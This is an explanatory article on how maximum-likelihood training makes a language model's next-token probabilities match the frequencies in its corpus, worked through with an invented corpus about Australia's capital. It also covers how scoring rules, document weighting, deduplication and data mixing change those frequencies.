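# Maximum-likelihood training and how closely a language model reproduces the frequencies in its corpus

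## What a language model is trained to predict

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The large language models inside products such as ChatGPT start out as programs of this kind. Their developers run the program over a very large body of text, position by position, and adjust its internal numbers (the parameters) so that it gives a higher probability to whatever did come next. The result is a base model. Most developers then train it further to follow instructions and give the answers people prefer, and this post-training changes the probabilities again.

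The method goes back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In 1948 he built a series of increasingly close approximations to English, which *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) describes as next-token prediction under an older name. In one of them, each word is drawn at random with a probability equal to how often it follows the previous word in English. Shannon made the draws by hand, starting with a random page of a book he took at random from the shelf, so his sample roughly followed the word frequencies of printed books. Present-day models learn from trillions of words and use much more context than the previous word. It is harder to tell whether their probabilities still follow the frequencies in their training text.

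### Tokens, documents and the corpus

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters, including punctuation marks (Shanahan, 2022, *Talking About Large Language Models*). A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Two tokenizers may cut the same text differently, so *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of Romanian models, does not measure its sources in tokens. Its corpus contains 175.7 million documents and 92.4 billion words. The models' own tokenizer cuts this text into 131 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word, and a tokenizer fitted to English would give a different total.

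A document is one item of text as the developers collected it, such as a web page, a statute, an encyclopedia entry, or a forum thread. The corpus is all the documents that a model trains on, after filtering and mixing. The corpus behind *Manacá-1B* (2026), a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, has 33.7 million documents and about 20.1 billion tokens, or roughly 600 tokens per document. *Motif 3* (Motif Technologies, 2026) reports about 12.5 trillion tokens for a much larger model.

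Developers decide what goes into a training corpus. The *Manacá-1B* corpus is 73 percent web pages, 24 percent legal and legislative documents and 3 percent encyclopedic text, which are not the proportions in which Brazilians write. The developers of Soofi S, a German-English model with a corpus of roughly 27 trillion tokens, deliberately raised the share of German. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists each source's raw token count and the number of times training went through it. Frequencies in a corpus therefore depend on which texts the developers chose and, in some cases, on how many times they repeated them.

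A token's context is everything that precedes it. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) describes each position in a training text as a pair, with the preceding tokens as the input and the next token as the output. In the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the correct output after "The capital" is "of", after "The capital of" it is "Australia", and so on. A document of 100 tokens yields about 100 such pairs. Contexts can be as long as a whole book, since Motif 3 accepts up to 262,144 tokens.

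For any context, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. In the strict sense of the term, Shanahan (2024) writes in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, a large language model is this function from a sequence of tokens to a distribution over the next one, and it does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system such as a chatbot. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, use the context "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully" as an example. A good model puts much of its probability on "blue", "green" and "clear", which a reader would expect to come next, and very little on "refrigerator".

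### The probability of a passage

Next-token probabilities are enough to give a probability to a passage of any length. The chain rule of probability says that one multiplies them together:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁, w₂ and so on are the tokens in order, and the vertical bar means "given". The rule is exact. The result is approximate only when a model gets the individual factors wrong or its designers give it less than the full context.

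Jurafsky and Martin give an example based on 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a computer system answering questions about restaurants in Berkeley, California. Their bigram model predicts each word from the one before it, using probabilities calculated from counts. The word "i" occurs 2,533 times in these sentences and "want" follows it 827 times, so the probability of "want" after "i" is 0.33. For the sentence "i want english food", the model multiplies 0.25 (a sentence begins with "i"), 0.33, 0.0011 ("english" after "want"), 0.5 ("food" after "english") and 0.68 (the sentence ends after "food") to get 0.000031. In practice, programs add the logarithms of the probabilities, because the product becomes unmanageably small over a long text. A model like this matches the frequencies of its corpus by construction, at least for pairs of words, because its probabilities are calculated directly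 from those frequencies.

The last factor is the probability that the sentence ends, which is represented by an end-of-sequence symbol added to the vocabulary. Even with this symbol, the probabilities of all finite sequences may not sum to one. The lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) give the example of a coin whose first toss is fair. After heads, only heads can follow, while after tails, the next step is either tails again or the end, with equal chances. The next-step probabilities always sum to one, but half of the total probability goes to an endless run of heads, so the probabilities of all the finite sequences sum to only one half. According to Wagner and Abend, the usual language models meet known conditions that rule this out, so it is safe to treat their probabilities for finite texts as summing to one.

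The chain rule also gives the probability of a word that the tokenizer splits. If "Canberra" were two tokens, its probability after "The capital of Australia is" would be the probability of the first token multiplied by the probability of the second given the first.

### Producing text

To generate text, a program needs a rule for choosing one token from the distribution. The common rule, which *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) gives as the next step in practice, is to sample a token at random according to the probabilities. The program then adds that token to the context and runs the model again to choose the next one. The alternative is to take the most probable token every time.

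Sampling and always taking the most probable token can produce very different text from the same model. If a model gives one word a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4 after some context, sampling produces the second word 40% of the time, while the other rule never does. Wagner and Abend note that text sampled from a perfect model has the same distribution as the text the model learned from, and that a deterministic choice removes all of this variety. They also cite earlier findings that the most probable continuations make dull, predictable prose of low quality. With either rule, a reader can learn almost nothing about the probabilities from a single answer. One has to read the numbers directly or, where a company does not release them, sample many answers to the same prompt and count how often each appears.

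### Treating a model as a poll

Someone who gives a model the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was" seems to be asking about the Moon. Shanahan argued in his 2022 paper that the question is really another one: which words are most likely to follow this sequence, given the distribution of words in the vast public corpus of text? "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that. So is "the Shire" for a prompt about where Frodo Baggins returned after the destruction of the ring, although one is a fact about the world and the other a fact about a novel. (Shanahan has since objected to readers who took the paper as a reductionist verdict on these systems.)

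In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put multiple-choice questions to models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They took the probability each model assigned to each answer option as its next token, rescaled these probabilities to add up to one, and called the result the model's opinion distribution.

A figure of this kind could be read as the share of the model's corpus that says a particular thing, as a poll result gives the share of respondents who gave a particular answer. There is reason to expect something like this, because the quantity that developers minimise in training is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the corpus. But "share of the corpus" can mean several things, as a very small invented corpus shows.

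| Documents | Length of each | Named as the capital of Australia | Times in each document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 reference entries | 100 tokens | Canberra | 1 |
| 1 forum thread | 3,000 tokens | Sydney | 3 |
| 1 blog post | 400 tokens | Melbourne | 1 |

Each statement is "The capital of Australia is" followed by a city name, and each city name is a single token. For now, we take those five words to be the whole context. This is a simplification, because in the forum thread a model would also see the earlier posts, including their mentions of Sydney.

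Three valid ways of counting the same eight documents give different results. The documents contain ten statements about the capital. Six name Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne, which gives shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent. Counting documents instead gives Canberra 75 percent (six of eight) and the other two cities 12.5 percent each. Weighting the documents by length puts Sydney far ahead, because the forum thread that names it holds 3,000 of the 4,000 tokens.

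The empirical distribution is how often each continuation follows a context in the corpus, here 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time. The corpus is treated as a sample from a wider source distribution, which is what people would write after those words if one could collect far more text. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of the word "Chinese", which occurs 400 times in a corpus of a million words. Its share there is 0.0004, but it may be a very unlikely word in some other corpus.

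### Three meanings of a probability

Even if a model matched its corpus perfectly, it would still be unclear what its probabilities represent. Wagner and Abend use a biased coin to distinguish three meanings that people give to a model's probability. In their example, the coin lands heads 60 times in 100, and the text so far describes someone tossing it.

If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the right probability for "heads" depends on what the probability represents. If it represents how often people write "heads" at this point in a text, it may well be above 0.6, since models commonly show a strong preference for the word. Wagner and Abend cite an experiment in which this preference persisted even when the prompt stated that the coin was fair. If it represents the chance that the coin lands heads, it is 0.6. If it represents the best answer, it is 1, because a person who has not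 seen the toss and wants to be right as often as possible should say "heads" every time.

In the invented corpus, 60 percent of the statements about the capital of Australia name Canberra. Canberra is the capital, so the true probability is 100 percent, and the best answer is always Canberra. The question about polls concerns only how often the writing names each city. A probability of 0.3 for Sydney would match the share of statements in the corpus that name Sydney, even though it would be wrong as the probability that Sydney is the capital.

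Wagner and Abend say that how often people write about events matches how often the events happen only if the training data consists solely of faithful reports, in the proportions in which the events happen. They say this is uncommon. In their example, people seldom mention the colour of a yellow banana, so models lean towards describing bananas as green.

Which meaning applies also depends on the wording of the prompt. After the bare words "The keys to the cabinet", the probabilities of "is" and "are" should resemble their frequencies in the training data. If the prompt instead quotes those words and asks which word is most likely to follow, the model should answer with the more frequent continuation, so if that is "are", its probability should be close to 1. An earlier paper by Hu and Levy held that a perfect model would give the same probabilities in both cases, and found a gap. Wagner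 and Abend reply that there should be a gap. Their argument concerns an ideal model and does not establish that any actual model reproduces the frequencies after the bare words. It does mean that a test of frequencies has to use prompts that the model continues rather than questions that it answers.

Wagner and Abend's last example, the closest to an actual poll, is based on a 2022 survey of American adults. They suppose that 80 percent say the Earth is round, 10 percent say it is flat and 10 percent are not sure. A model that sampled its answers in these proportions would claim that the Earth is flat in about one conversation in ten, and the person in that conversation would not see the other nine. Wagner and Abend would rather have a model describe the division of opinion in a single answer or state its probabilities. They concede, though, that the probabilities models state are often poorly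 calibrated, meaning that things they rate 70 percent likely do not come true 70 percent of the time.

They also doubt that raw text would yield the survey's figures. Writers leave out the obvious and dwell on the unusual, and some groups write far more than others. A survey organisation corrects for this by choosing and weighting its respondents. In the invented corpus, all three mentions of Sydney come from one forum thread, and possibly from one person.

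## Why minimising cross-entropy leads to the corpus frequencies

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its corpus. For a language model, the loss is the cross-entropy. This is the average, over all positions in the corpus, of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a token given a probability of 1 adds 0 nats to the sum being averaged, one given 0.5 adds 0.69, and one given 0.01 adds 4.61.

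Minimising cross-entropy means choosing the parameters that make the corpus most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. By the chain rule, the logarithm of the corpus's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its next-token probabilities. Cross-entropy is minus that sum, divided by the number of tokens.

In the invented corpus, a model that matches the shares of the ten statements, 0.6 for Canberra, 0.3 for Sydney and 0.1 for Melbourne, has an average loss over the ten positions of

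−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.898 nats.

A model that gives the three cities probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has a loss of about 1.262. It does better than the model that matches the frequencies on the six mentions of Canberra, but much worse on the other four. The matching model makes the ten endings about 38 times as probable.

### Entropy and KL divergence

No other choice of probabilities does better than 0.898 here, and splitting the cross-entropy into two parts shows why. Write p for the empirical distribution after some context and q for the model's distribution. Adding and subtracting the same term gives

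−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q),

where the sums run over all possible next tokens. The left side is the cross-entropy. The first term on the right is the entropy of the empirical distribution, which depends only on the corpus, so training cannot change it. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the empirical distribution to the model, and it is the only part that training can reduce.

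The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. To prove this, note that the logarithm of any positive number x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Since log(q/p) is therefore at most q/p − 1, minus the KL divergence is at most Σ q − Σ p, where the sums run only over tokens that occur after the context. The p's add up to one and the q's to at most one, so this difference is zero or less. Equality requires q/p = 1 for every such token. The cross-entropy therefore reaches its minimum exactly when the model's probabilities equal the corpus frequencies.

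The table gives both quantities for five models of the invented corpus.

| Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Cross-entropy (nats) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.898 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.099 | 0.201 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.262 | 0.364 |
| 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.854 | 0.956 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

Cotterell and colleagues motivate the loss with information theory, which interprets these numbers in terms of message length. Suppose someone has to send a message saying which city each statement names. The best code for a set of probabilities gives likely cities shorter messages, with each length in bits equal to minus the base-2 logarithm of the city's probability. A code that fits the corpus frequencies uses 1.30 bits per statement on average. A code that fits the 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 model uses 1.82, because it uses 4.3 bits each time the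 city is Sydney. The difference of 0.52 is the KL divergence in bits.

Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) state the result for whole language models in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*. They write the loss as an average over contexts, where the loss for each context is a KL divergence plus a constant. The unique minimiser is therefore the true distribution of the next word after every context that can occur. When the average runs over a finite corpus, the true distribution is the empirical distribution.

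### The same result by counting

*LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) gives a second proof, which derives the formula directly from raw counts. It presents the proof for systems that recommend products or films by predicting a user's next choice. These systems train on the same loss, and the argument holds for any list of contexts and next items.

Suppose a context occurs N times in the corpus, and continuation k follows it Nₖ times. If the model gives that continuation probability qₖ, the context contributes −Σ Nₖ log qₖ to the total loss. We want the qₖ that minimise this sum, given that they must add up to one. Without that condition, raising every probability would lower the loss.

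The standard tool for a minimum under a condition is a Lagrange multiplier, an extra unknown λ that multiplies the condition and joins the expression:

L = −Σ Nₖ log qₖ + λ(Σ qₖ − 1).

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each qₖ is zero, so −Nₖ/qₖ + λ = 0 and qₖ = Nₖ/λ. The probabilities add up to one, and the counts add up to N, so λ must equal N. Hence

qₖ = Nₖ/N,

the count of the continuation divided by the count of the context. For Canberra this is 6/10. Because minus the logarithm is a convex (bowl-shaped) function, the point is a minimum and there is only one.

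In the condition Nₖ/qₖ = λ, the ratio Nₖ/qₖ is the rate at which the loss falls as the probability of continuation k rises. For the model with 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, this rate is 6/0.9 ≈ 6.7 for Canberra and 3/0.05 = 60 for Sydney, so moving a little probability from Canberra to Sydney lowers the Sydney term of the loss by nine times as much as it raises the Canberra term. At 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 the rate is 10 for all three cities, and no transfer reduces the loss.

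Each of the ten statements has equal weight in the count, wherever it occurs. The next section looks more closely at documents of different lengths.

### What a training step does

Large models are trained in many small steps rather than by solving these equations. Each step uses the gradient, which measures how the loss would change in response to a slight change in each of the model's parameters.

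A language model does not produce probabilities directly. It first computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results are positive and add up to one. With zₖ for the score of token k, the loss at a position where token y came next is

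−log q_y = −z_y + log Σ e^(zⱼ).

For the token that occurred, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to its score is its predicted probability minus 1. For every other token, the gradient is just the predicted probability. Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient, so the score of the token that occurred goes up and all the others go down. The size of each change depends on how far the predicted probability was from 1 for the token that occurred, or from 0 for the others.

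For the model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.9 and Sydney and Melbourne 0.05 each, a statement that names Canberra pushes the Canberra score up by only 0.1, because that probability is already high. A statement that names Sydney pushes the Canberra score down by 0.9 and the Sydney score up by 0.95. Over the ten statements, the Canberra score receives six upward pushes of 0.1 and four downward pushes of 0.9, for a net downward push of 3.0. The Sydney and Melbourne scores receive net upward pushes of 2.5 and 0.5.

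Averaging these pushes over the ten statements and applying them in full changes the probabilities to about 0.85, 0.08 and 0.07, each closer to the corpus frequency than before. Further steps continue in the same direction until the pushes cancel, which happens only when the probabilities equal the corpus frequencies. When Canberra's probability is 0.6, its score receives six upward pushes of 0.4 and four downward pushes of 0.6, and both add up to 2.4. For Sydney at 0.3, three upward pushes of 0.7 balance seven downward pushes of 0.3, and for Melbourne at 0.1, one upward push of 0.9 balances nine downward pushes of 0.1. In general, the average push on each score is the corpus frequency minus the model's probability, so it is zero for all tokens only when the two are equal.

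At this point, every statement that names Sydney still raises the Sydney score, and every other statement lowers it. The probabilities of a model that trains on one small batch of text after another therefore keep moving slightly around the corpus frequencies. Developers reduce this movement by taking smaller steps towards the end of training.

In a real model, the gradient with respect to the scores passes back to the parameters that produced them. Saunshi and colleagues calculate the gradient one stage back, where it is again the difference between predicted and true probabilities, but multiplied by the vectors the model uses to represent words.

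### Losses that favour the most common answer

Minimising cross-entropy leads a model to match the corpus frequencies, but minimising other plausible losses does not. Suppose that developers trained a model to give the right answer as often as possible, where "right" means the city that the document goes on to name. If the model always answers with its most probable city, the loss depends only on which city that is. Models that give Canberra 0.4, 0.6 or 0.9, with less for each of the others, are all wrong on four of the ten statements, so they all have the same loss. This loss is also hard to train on, because small changes to the parameters usually leave the top answer unchanged. *Softmax Classification*, a tutorial for the Knet software library, describes the gradient as either undefined or unhelpful, and then turns to likelihood over a full distribution.

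Suppose instead that the model draws its answer at random from its own distribution. A model that matches the frequencies is right with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, while one that always says Canberra is right with probability 0.6. Training to maximise the probability of a right answer would therefore move all the probability to Canberra, and it would do the same if Canberra's share were 40 percent and the others had 30 percent each.

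Statisticians describe the property that separates cross-entropy from these alternatives in terms of scoring rules. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a probability forecast based on the outcome. Let S(P, Q) be the average penalty for forecast P when outcomes follow the distribution Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, so that no forecast has a lower average penalty than Q. It is strictly proper if equality holds only when P = Q.

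The idea of a proper scoring rule came partly from weather forecasting. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace it to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. A forecaster rewarded only for being right has a reason to round 60 percent up to 100. Under a strictly proper rule, the forecaster's best policy is to state the probability they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, think that Winkler and Murphy coined the name in 1968.

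Minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome is a strictly proper scoring rule. Brier's rule is another. For a yes-or-no event, its penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the event is "the statement names Canberra" and it happens 60% of the time, a forecast of 0.6 has an average penalty of 0.24, and a forecast of 0.9 has 0.33. Waghmare and Ziegel show that any scoring rule splits into an entropy and a divergence, as cross-entropy does. Under Brier's rule, the entropy in this example is 0.24, and the divergence for the 0.9 forecast is the squared error, 0.3² = 0.09.

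They also extend the definition to forecasts that depend on a context, as a language model's do. A rule is strictly proper exactly when the average penalty over all contexts is lowest only for a model that gives the right distribution in every context that has a chance of occurring. So the corpus frequencies would also be the ideal for a language model trained on Brier's rule. The choice of the logarithm affects what happens when the model cannot reach that ideal.

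### Zero probabilities and the direction of KL divergence

The logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the probability that a model gives to the actual token approaches zero. A model that gave Melbourne zero probability in some context would have infinite loss if Melbourne appeared there even once in a corpus of trillions of tokens. Gneiting and Raftery's theory allows for this, with a score of minus infinity when something happens that a forecaster had given zero probability. Brier's rule has a maximum penalty, and a forecast that "Canberra" was certain would receive an average penalty of only 0.4.

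Softmax never produces an exact zero, so in practice the loss stays finite, but it can be very large. A model that gives Melbourne a probability of one in a million, and splits the rest two to one between Canberra and Sydney, has a KL divergence of about 1.06 nats, even though Melbourne accounts for only a tenth of the statements. To keep the loss low, a model must give some probability to every minority continuation in its corpus, including false ones.

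The opposite mistake, giving probability to words that never follow this context, raises the loss very little. If a model matches the proportions among the three cities but gives 1 percent of its probability to such words, its loss rises by only 0.01 nats. Cotterell and colleagues observe that cross-entropy does not explicitly penalise this extra coverage, so models spread some probability over gibberish. It does penalise it indirectly, because probability on gibberish is not available for anything else, but the penalty is small. The training updates that lower an unseen word's score also shrink as its probability shrinks, and Han and colleagues note that the score would have to fall to minus infinity for the probability to reach the corpus frequency of zero.

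This imbalance arises because minimising cross-entropy minimises the KL divergence in the direction that weights log(p/q) by the corpus frequencies p. The reverse divergence, Σ q log(q/p), weights by the model's own probabilities q and generally has a different value. For the model with 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the divergence is 0.364 nats in the usual direction and 0.241 in reverse. For a model that always answers Canberra, it is infinite in the usual direction but 0.511 in reverse, because the reverse formula gives no weight to continuations that the model never produces.

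Both versions are zero only when the distributions are equal, so a model that can match its corpus exactly would learn the same distribution by minimising either one. The direction matters when an exact match is impossible. Suppose a model must either give each city a third, or give Canberra two thirds, Sydney one third and Melbourne nothing.

| Measure of mismatch with the corpus | A third each | Two thirds, one third, nothing |
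|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, as in cross-entropy | 0.201 | infinite |
| KL divergence, reversed | 0.241 | 0.105 |
| Squared differences, as in Brier's rule | 0.127 | 0.016 |

Cross-entropy favours equal thirds, which overstate the rarest answer and understate the most common one. The other two measures favour dropping Melbourne. Waghmare and Ziegel note more generally that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. Cotterell and colleagues call ordinary KL divergence mean-seeking, because the model spreads its probability to cover everything, and reversed KL divergence mode-seeking, because the model concentrates on the most likely text.

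They suggest that mode-seeking might better suit a program that writes text. But minimising the reversed divergence requires the probability that the source distribution gives to each passage the model writes, which nobody knows. Cross-entropy needs only samples of text, which a corpus supplies.

### What the proof assumes

Both proofs assume that the distribution after each context can be set independently, so changing the probabilities after "The capital of Australia is" does not affect those after any other context. Han and colleagues replace the neural network with a table that has one row of scores per context, and they present this as a best case rather than a description of how a real network works. A real model computes the scores for every context from the same parameters, so a training step that raises the probability of "Sydney" after "The capital of Australia is" may also raise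 it after "The largest city in Australia is". A later section discusses whether a model of finite size can match all its contexts at once.

The proofs also assume that training reaches the minimum. In practice, developers stop when the average loss over the whole corpus has nearly stopped improving, and rare contexts hardly affect that average. In the invented corpus, the ten statements about the capital occupy ten of 4,000 positions. Moving a model's probabilities from 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 to the exact frequencies would lower the average loss by about 0.0009 nats. In a corpus of trillions of tokens, the same ten statements would have no visible effect on the average.

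Han and colleagues make a similar argument about rare tokens. They analyse one simplified part of the network and find that early training steps reinforce each token in proportion to its frequency. Training may then stop while rare tokens are still far from their targets. If so, the resulting error favours what is common in the corpus.

The proofs don't cover contexts that never occur in the corpus, where the formula would divide zero by zero. A long context usually occurs only once, and the formula then gives a probability of 1 to the token that followed it. This minimises the loss exactly but predicts poorly what people would write, a problem covered in the section on smoothing. The proofs also apply only when the loss is cross-entropy alone. Adding a term that penalises large parameters, for example, moves the minimum away from the corpus frequencies.

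Matching the corpus is only a step towards matching the source distribution. The corpus frequencies converge to that distribution as the corpus grows, provided the texts are independent samples from one distribution, as Cotterell and colleagues assume. The three mentions of Sydney in a single forum thread, for example, are not independent.

Saunshi and colleagues conclude that one cannot expect a model to reach the optimum in practice, because of limits on training, data and what the model can represent. They use the optimum to show the best that language modelling could do.

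### The loss has no term for truth

The only facts about the world in these formulas are counts of which token followed which context. Swapping "Canberra" and "Sydney" throughout the invented corpus would simply swap the two names in this section's results, and training would lead the model to give Sydney a probability of 0.6. A model that leans towards the true answer can also have a higher loss than one that doesn't. The model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 1.262, while a model that gives each city a third has a loss of 1.099.

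The word "honest", common in work on scoring rules, can mislead when applied to language models. A weather forecaster who states a 60 percent chance of rain is scored on whether it rains, whereas a language model is scored on what somebody wrote next.

The loss also treats text by people and text by earlier models alike. Han and colleagues use the count formula to study what happens when developers repeatedly train new models on a mixture of fresh human choices and the previous model's output. Each new model matches the frequencies of its own training data. On average the shares stay the same as among humans, but any finite sample differs from them by chance, and the next model learns those chance differences too, so the distribution becomes more concentrated with each round. If people named the three cities in the proportions 60, 30 and 10, two of their statements drawn at random would agree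 46 percent of the time. Two answers from a model that matched a sample of ten such statements would agree 51 percent of the time on average, and this figure would rise further as later models trained partly on its answers.

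## How much each document counts

In the invented corpus, the forum thread holds 75 percent of the tokens, so it supplies 75 percent of the predictions that make up the loss. It contains only 30 percent of the statements about the capital, so it supplies 30 percent of the predictions that follow "The capital of Australia is". Only the 30 percent share affects the probability of Sydney after those words.

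The thread supplies 3,000 of the 4,000 terms in the cross-entropy, and 75 percent of the loss in nats if its tokens are as hard to predict as the others. But 2,997 of its terms are for tokens that follow other contexts. If the thread grew to 30,000 tokens without mentioning the capital again, it would make up 97 percent of the corpus, and a model that matched the frequencies would still give Sydney a probability of 0.3. The longer thread would, however, fill more contexts with its own wording and use more of the capacity of a model that cannot match every context at once.

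These ways of counting also give different results for real corpora. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes its training data along with its models. Academic PDFs make up 1 percent of the documents Ai2 collected but 10 percent of the tokens, because the average PDF has about 9,600 tokens and the average web page about 840. Neither percentage measures how often those PDFs mention Canberra.

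### The weighted count

Suppose that a developer gives each document d a weight w(d), so that every token in it counts w(d) times in the loss. Write N(d) for the number of times a context occurs in the document, and Nₖ(d) for the number of times continuation k follows it there. The total loss after that context is

−Σ w(d) Nₖ(d) log qₖ,

where the sum runs over all documents and all continuations. This is the expression from the last section with weighted counts in place of plain ones, so the same argument with a Lagrange multiplier gives the minimum:

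qₖ = Σ w(d) Nₖ(d) / Σ w(d) N(d).

The probability of a continuation is its weighted count divided by the weighted count of the context, with both counts summed over documents. Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change the probability, because the number cancels. A weight of 0 removes a document, and a weight of 2 has the same effect as adding a second copy. If the training program reads a document with a probability of one half, the document's weight is one half on average.

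The table applies the formula to the eight invented documents under five rules.

| Rule | Weight of an entry | Weight of the thread | Weight of the blog post | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token counts the same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| One vote per document | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Loss averaged within each document | 1/100 | 1/3,000 | 1/400 | 0.945 | 0.016 | 0.039 |
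| Thread sampled twice | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Six entries treated as copies of one | 1/6 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Sydney's probability ranges from under 2 percent to 60 percent, although nobody has changed a word of the text.

Training on a corpus usually follows the first rule. Programs join documents end to end and cut the result into sequences of equal length (8,192 tokens for most of the training of the German-English model Soofi S). Each step then averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch, regardless of which document they came from. The third rule applies if a program instead averages the loss within each document and then averages the results. A token in a 100-token entry then counts 30 times as much as a token in the 3,000-token thread, and the thread has almost no influence on what the model learns about the capital.

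The second rule most resembles a poll in which each respondent gives one answer. No fixed set of document weights can produce it for every question. The thread needs a weight of one third for the capital of Australia, because it mentions the capital three times, but it would need a weight of one seventh for the country's largest city if it mentioned that seven times. To give each document one vote on every question, a developer would have to weight individual tokens according to how often their context occurs in the document.

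### Filtering and the removal of duplicates

Developers set most weights to zero before training starts. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They removed spam, adult sites, very short and very long documents, documents with a lot of internal repetition, and non-English documents, which left about 38.8 billion. Text that a filter removes adds nothing to the weighted count. If a filter dropped forum threads from the invented corpus, Canberra would rise to 0.86, Melbourne would rise to 0.14, and Sydney would have no count.

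They then removed duplicates in three stages. The first deleted exact copies of whole documents and cut the collection from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. The second removed near-copies, such as the same article on several sites with different headers, and kept only the most recently collected version of each. That left 9.8 billion. The third removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, usually boilerplate such as page footers, but kept at least one occurrence of each. This cut the remaining text by 14 percent and left about 9.7 billion documents, a quarter of the number before deduplication.

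In the formula, the first two stages divide a document's weight by its number of copies. This can make the frequencies more or less representative, depending on where the copies came from, which a program cannot determine by comparing text. If six websites republished one entry about Australia, the corpus contained one person's statement six times, and keeping a single copy represents the writing better. But if six people wrote short entries that happened to be nearly identical, as reference entries often are, removing five of them discards five independent statements.

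Deduplication also treats repetition within a document differently from repetition across documents. The sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is 34 bytes long, far below the 500-byte threshold, so all three mentions in the thread survive. Under the same threshold, a common claim that thousands of people have made in their own words also survives, while a press release that thousands of sites have copied is reduced to one occurrence. Deduplication therefore reduces the weight of copied text relative to text that people wrote separately.

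Ettinger and colleagues cite an earlier finding that documents with more copies are better on average, though the number of copies is only a weak sign of quality. They deliberately discarded this signal because they wanted a corpus with little repetition, to which they could later add repetition of their own choosing.

Many earlier corpora had only been through the first stage, or something like it. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, searched two widely used web corpora, OpenWebText and C4, for repeated sequences of 400 characters. Although the builders of both corpora had removed duplicate documents, each still contained millions of sequences that occurred ten times or more, and a few that occurred tens of thousands of times. Each of those occurrences counts fully in the formula. (How often models reproduce such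 passages is a matter for the section on tests against a known distribution.)

### Mixing proportions

After cleaning, developers decide how much of the training text should come from each source. A source's weight per token is the number of tokens it supplies in training divided by the number it has in the cleaned collection, or pool. Ettinger and colleagues publish both numbers for Olmo 3, whose pool has 9.31 trillion tokens and whose training mix has 5.93 trillion. The table gives the shares and weights calculated from these numbers.

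| Source | Share of the pool | Share of the training mix | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Program code | 1.5% | 6.9% | 2.99 |
| Web pages about mathematics | 0.37% | 2.56% | 4.46 |
| Scientific papers in LaTeX | 0.23% | 0.86% | 2.37 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.68 |

On average, a token from a mathematics page counts eight times as much as one from an ordinary web page. A token from Wikipedia counts about 1.2 times as much.

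Ettinger and colleagues chose these proportions by experiment. They trained many very small models (30 million parameters) on 3 billion tokens each, with a different mixture for each model, drawn at random around the natural one. They measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to a set of benchmark tasks, fitted a statistical model to predict this from the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. They did not let any source or topic repeat more than about four to seven times.

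For web pages, the search greatly increased the share of science, mathematics and software. In models with a billion parameters, the new mixture improved predictions on 41 of 54 tasks and worsened them slightly on the other 13. When the researchers replaced the benchmark tasks with sets that emphasised question answering, mathematics or coding, the search returned different mixtures. The weights therefore depend on which tests the developers want a model to do well on. The search does not measure how many people hold a view or how widely a text has circulated.

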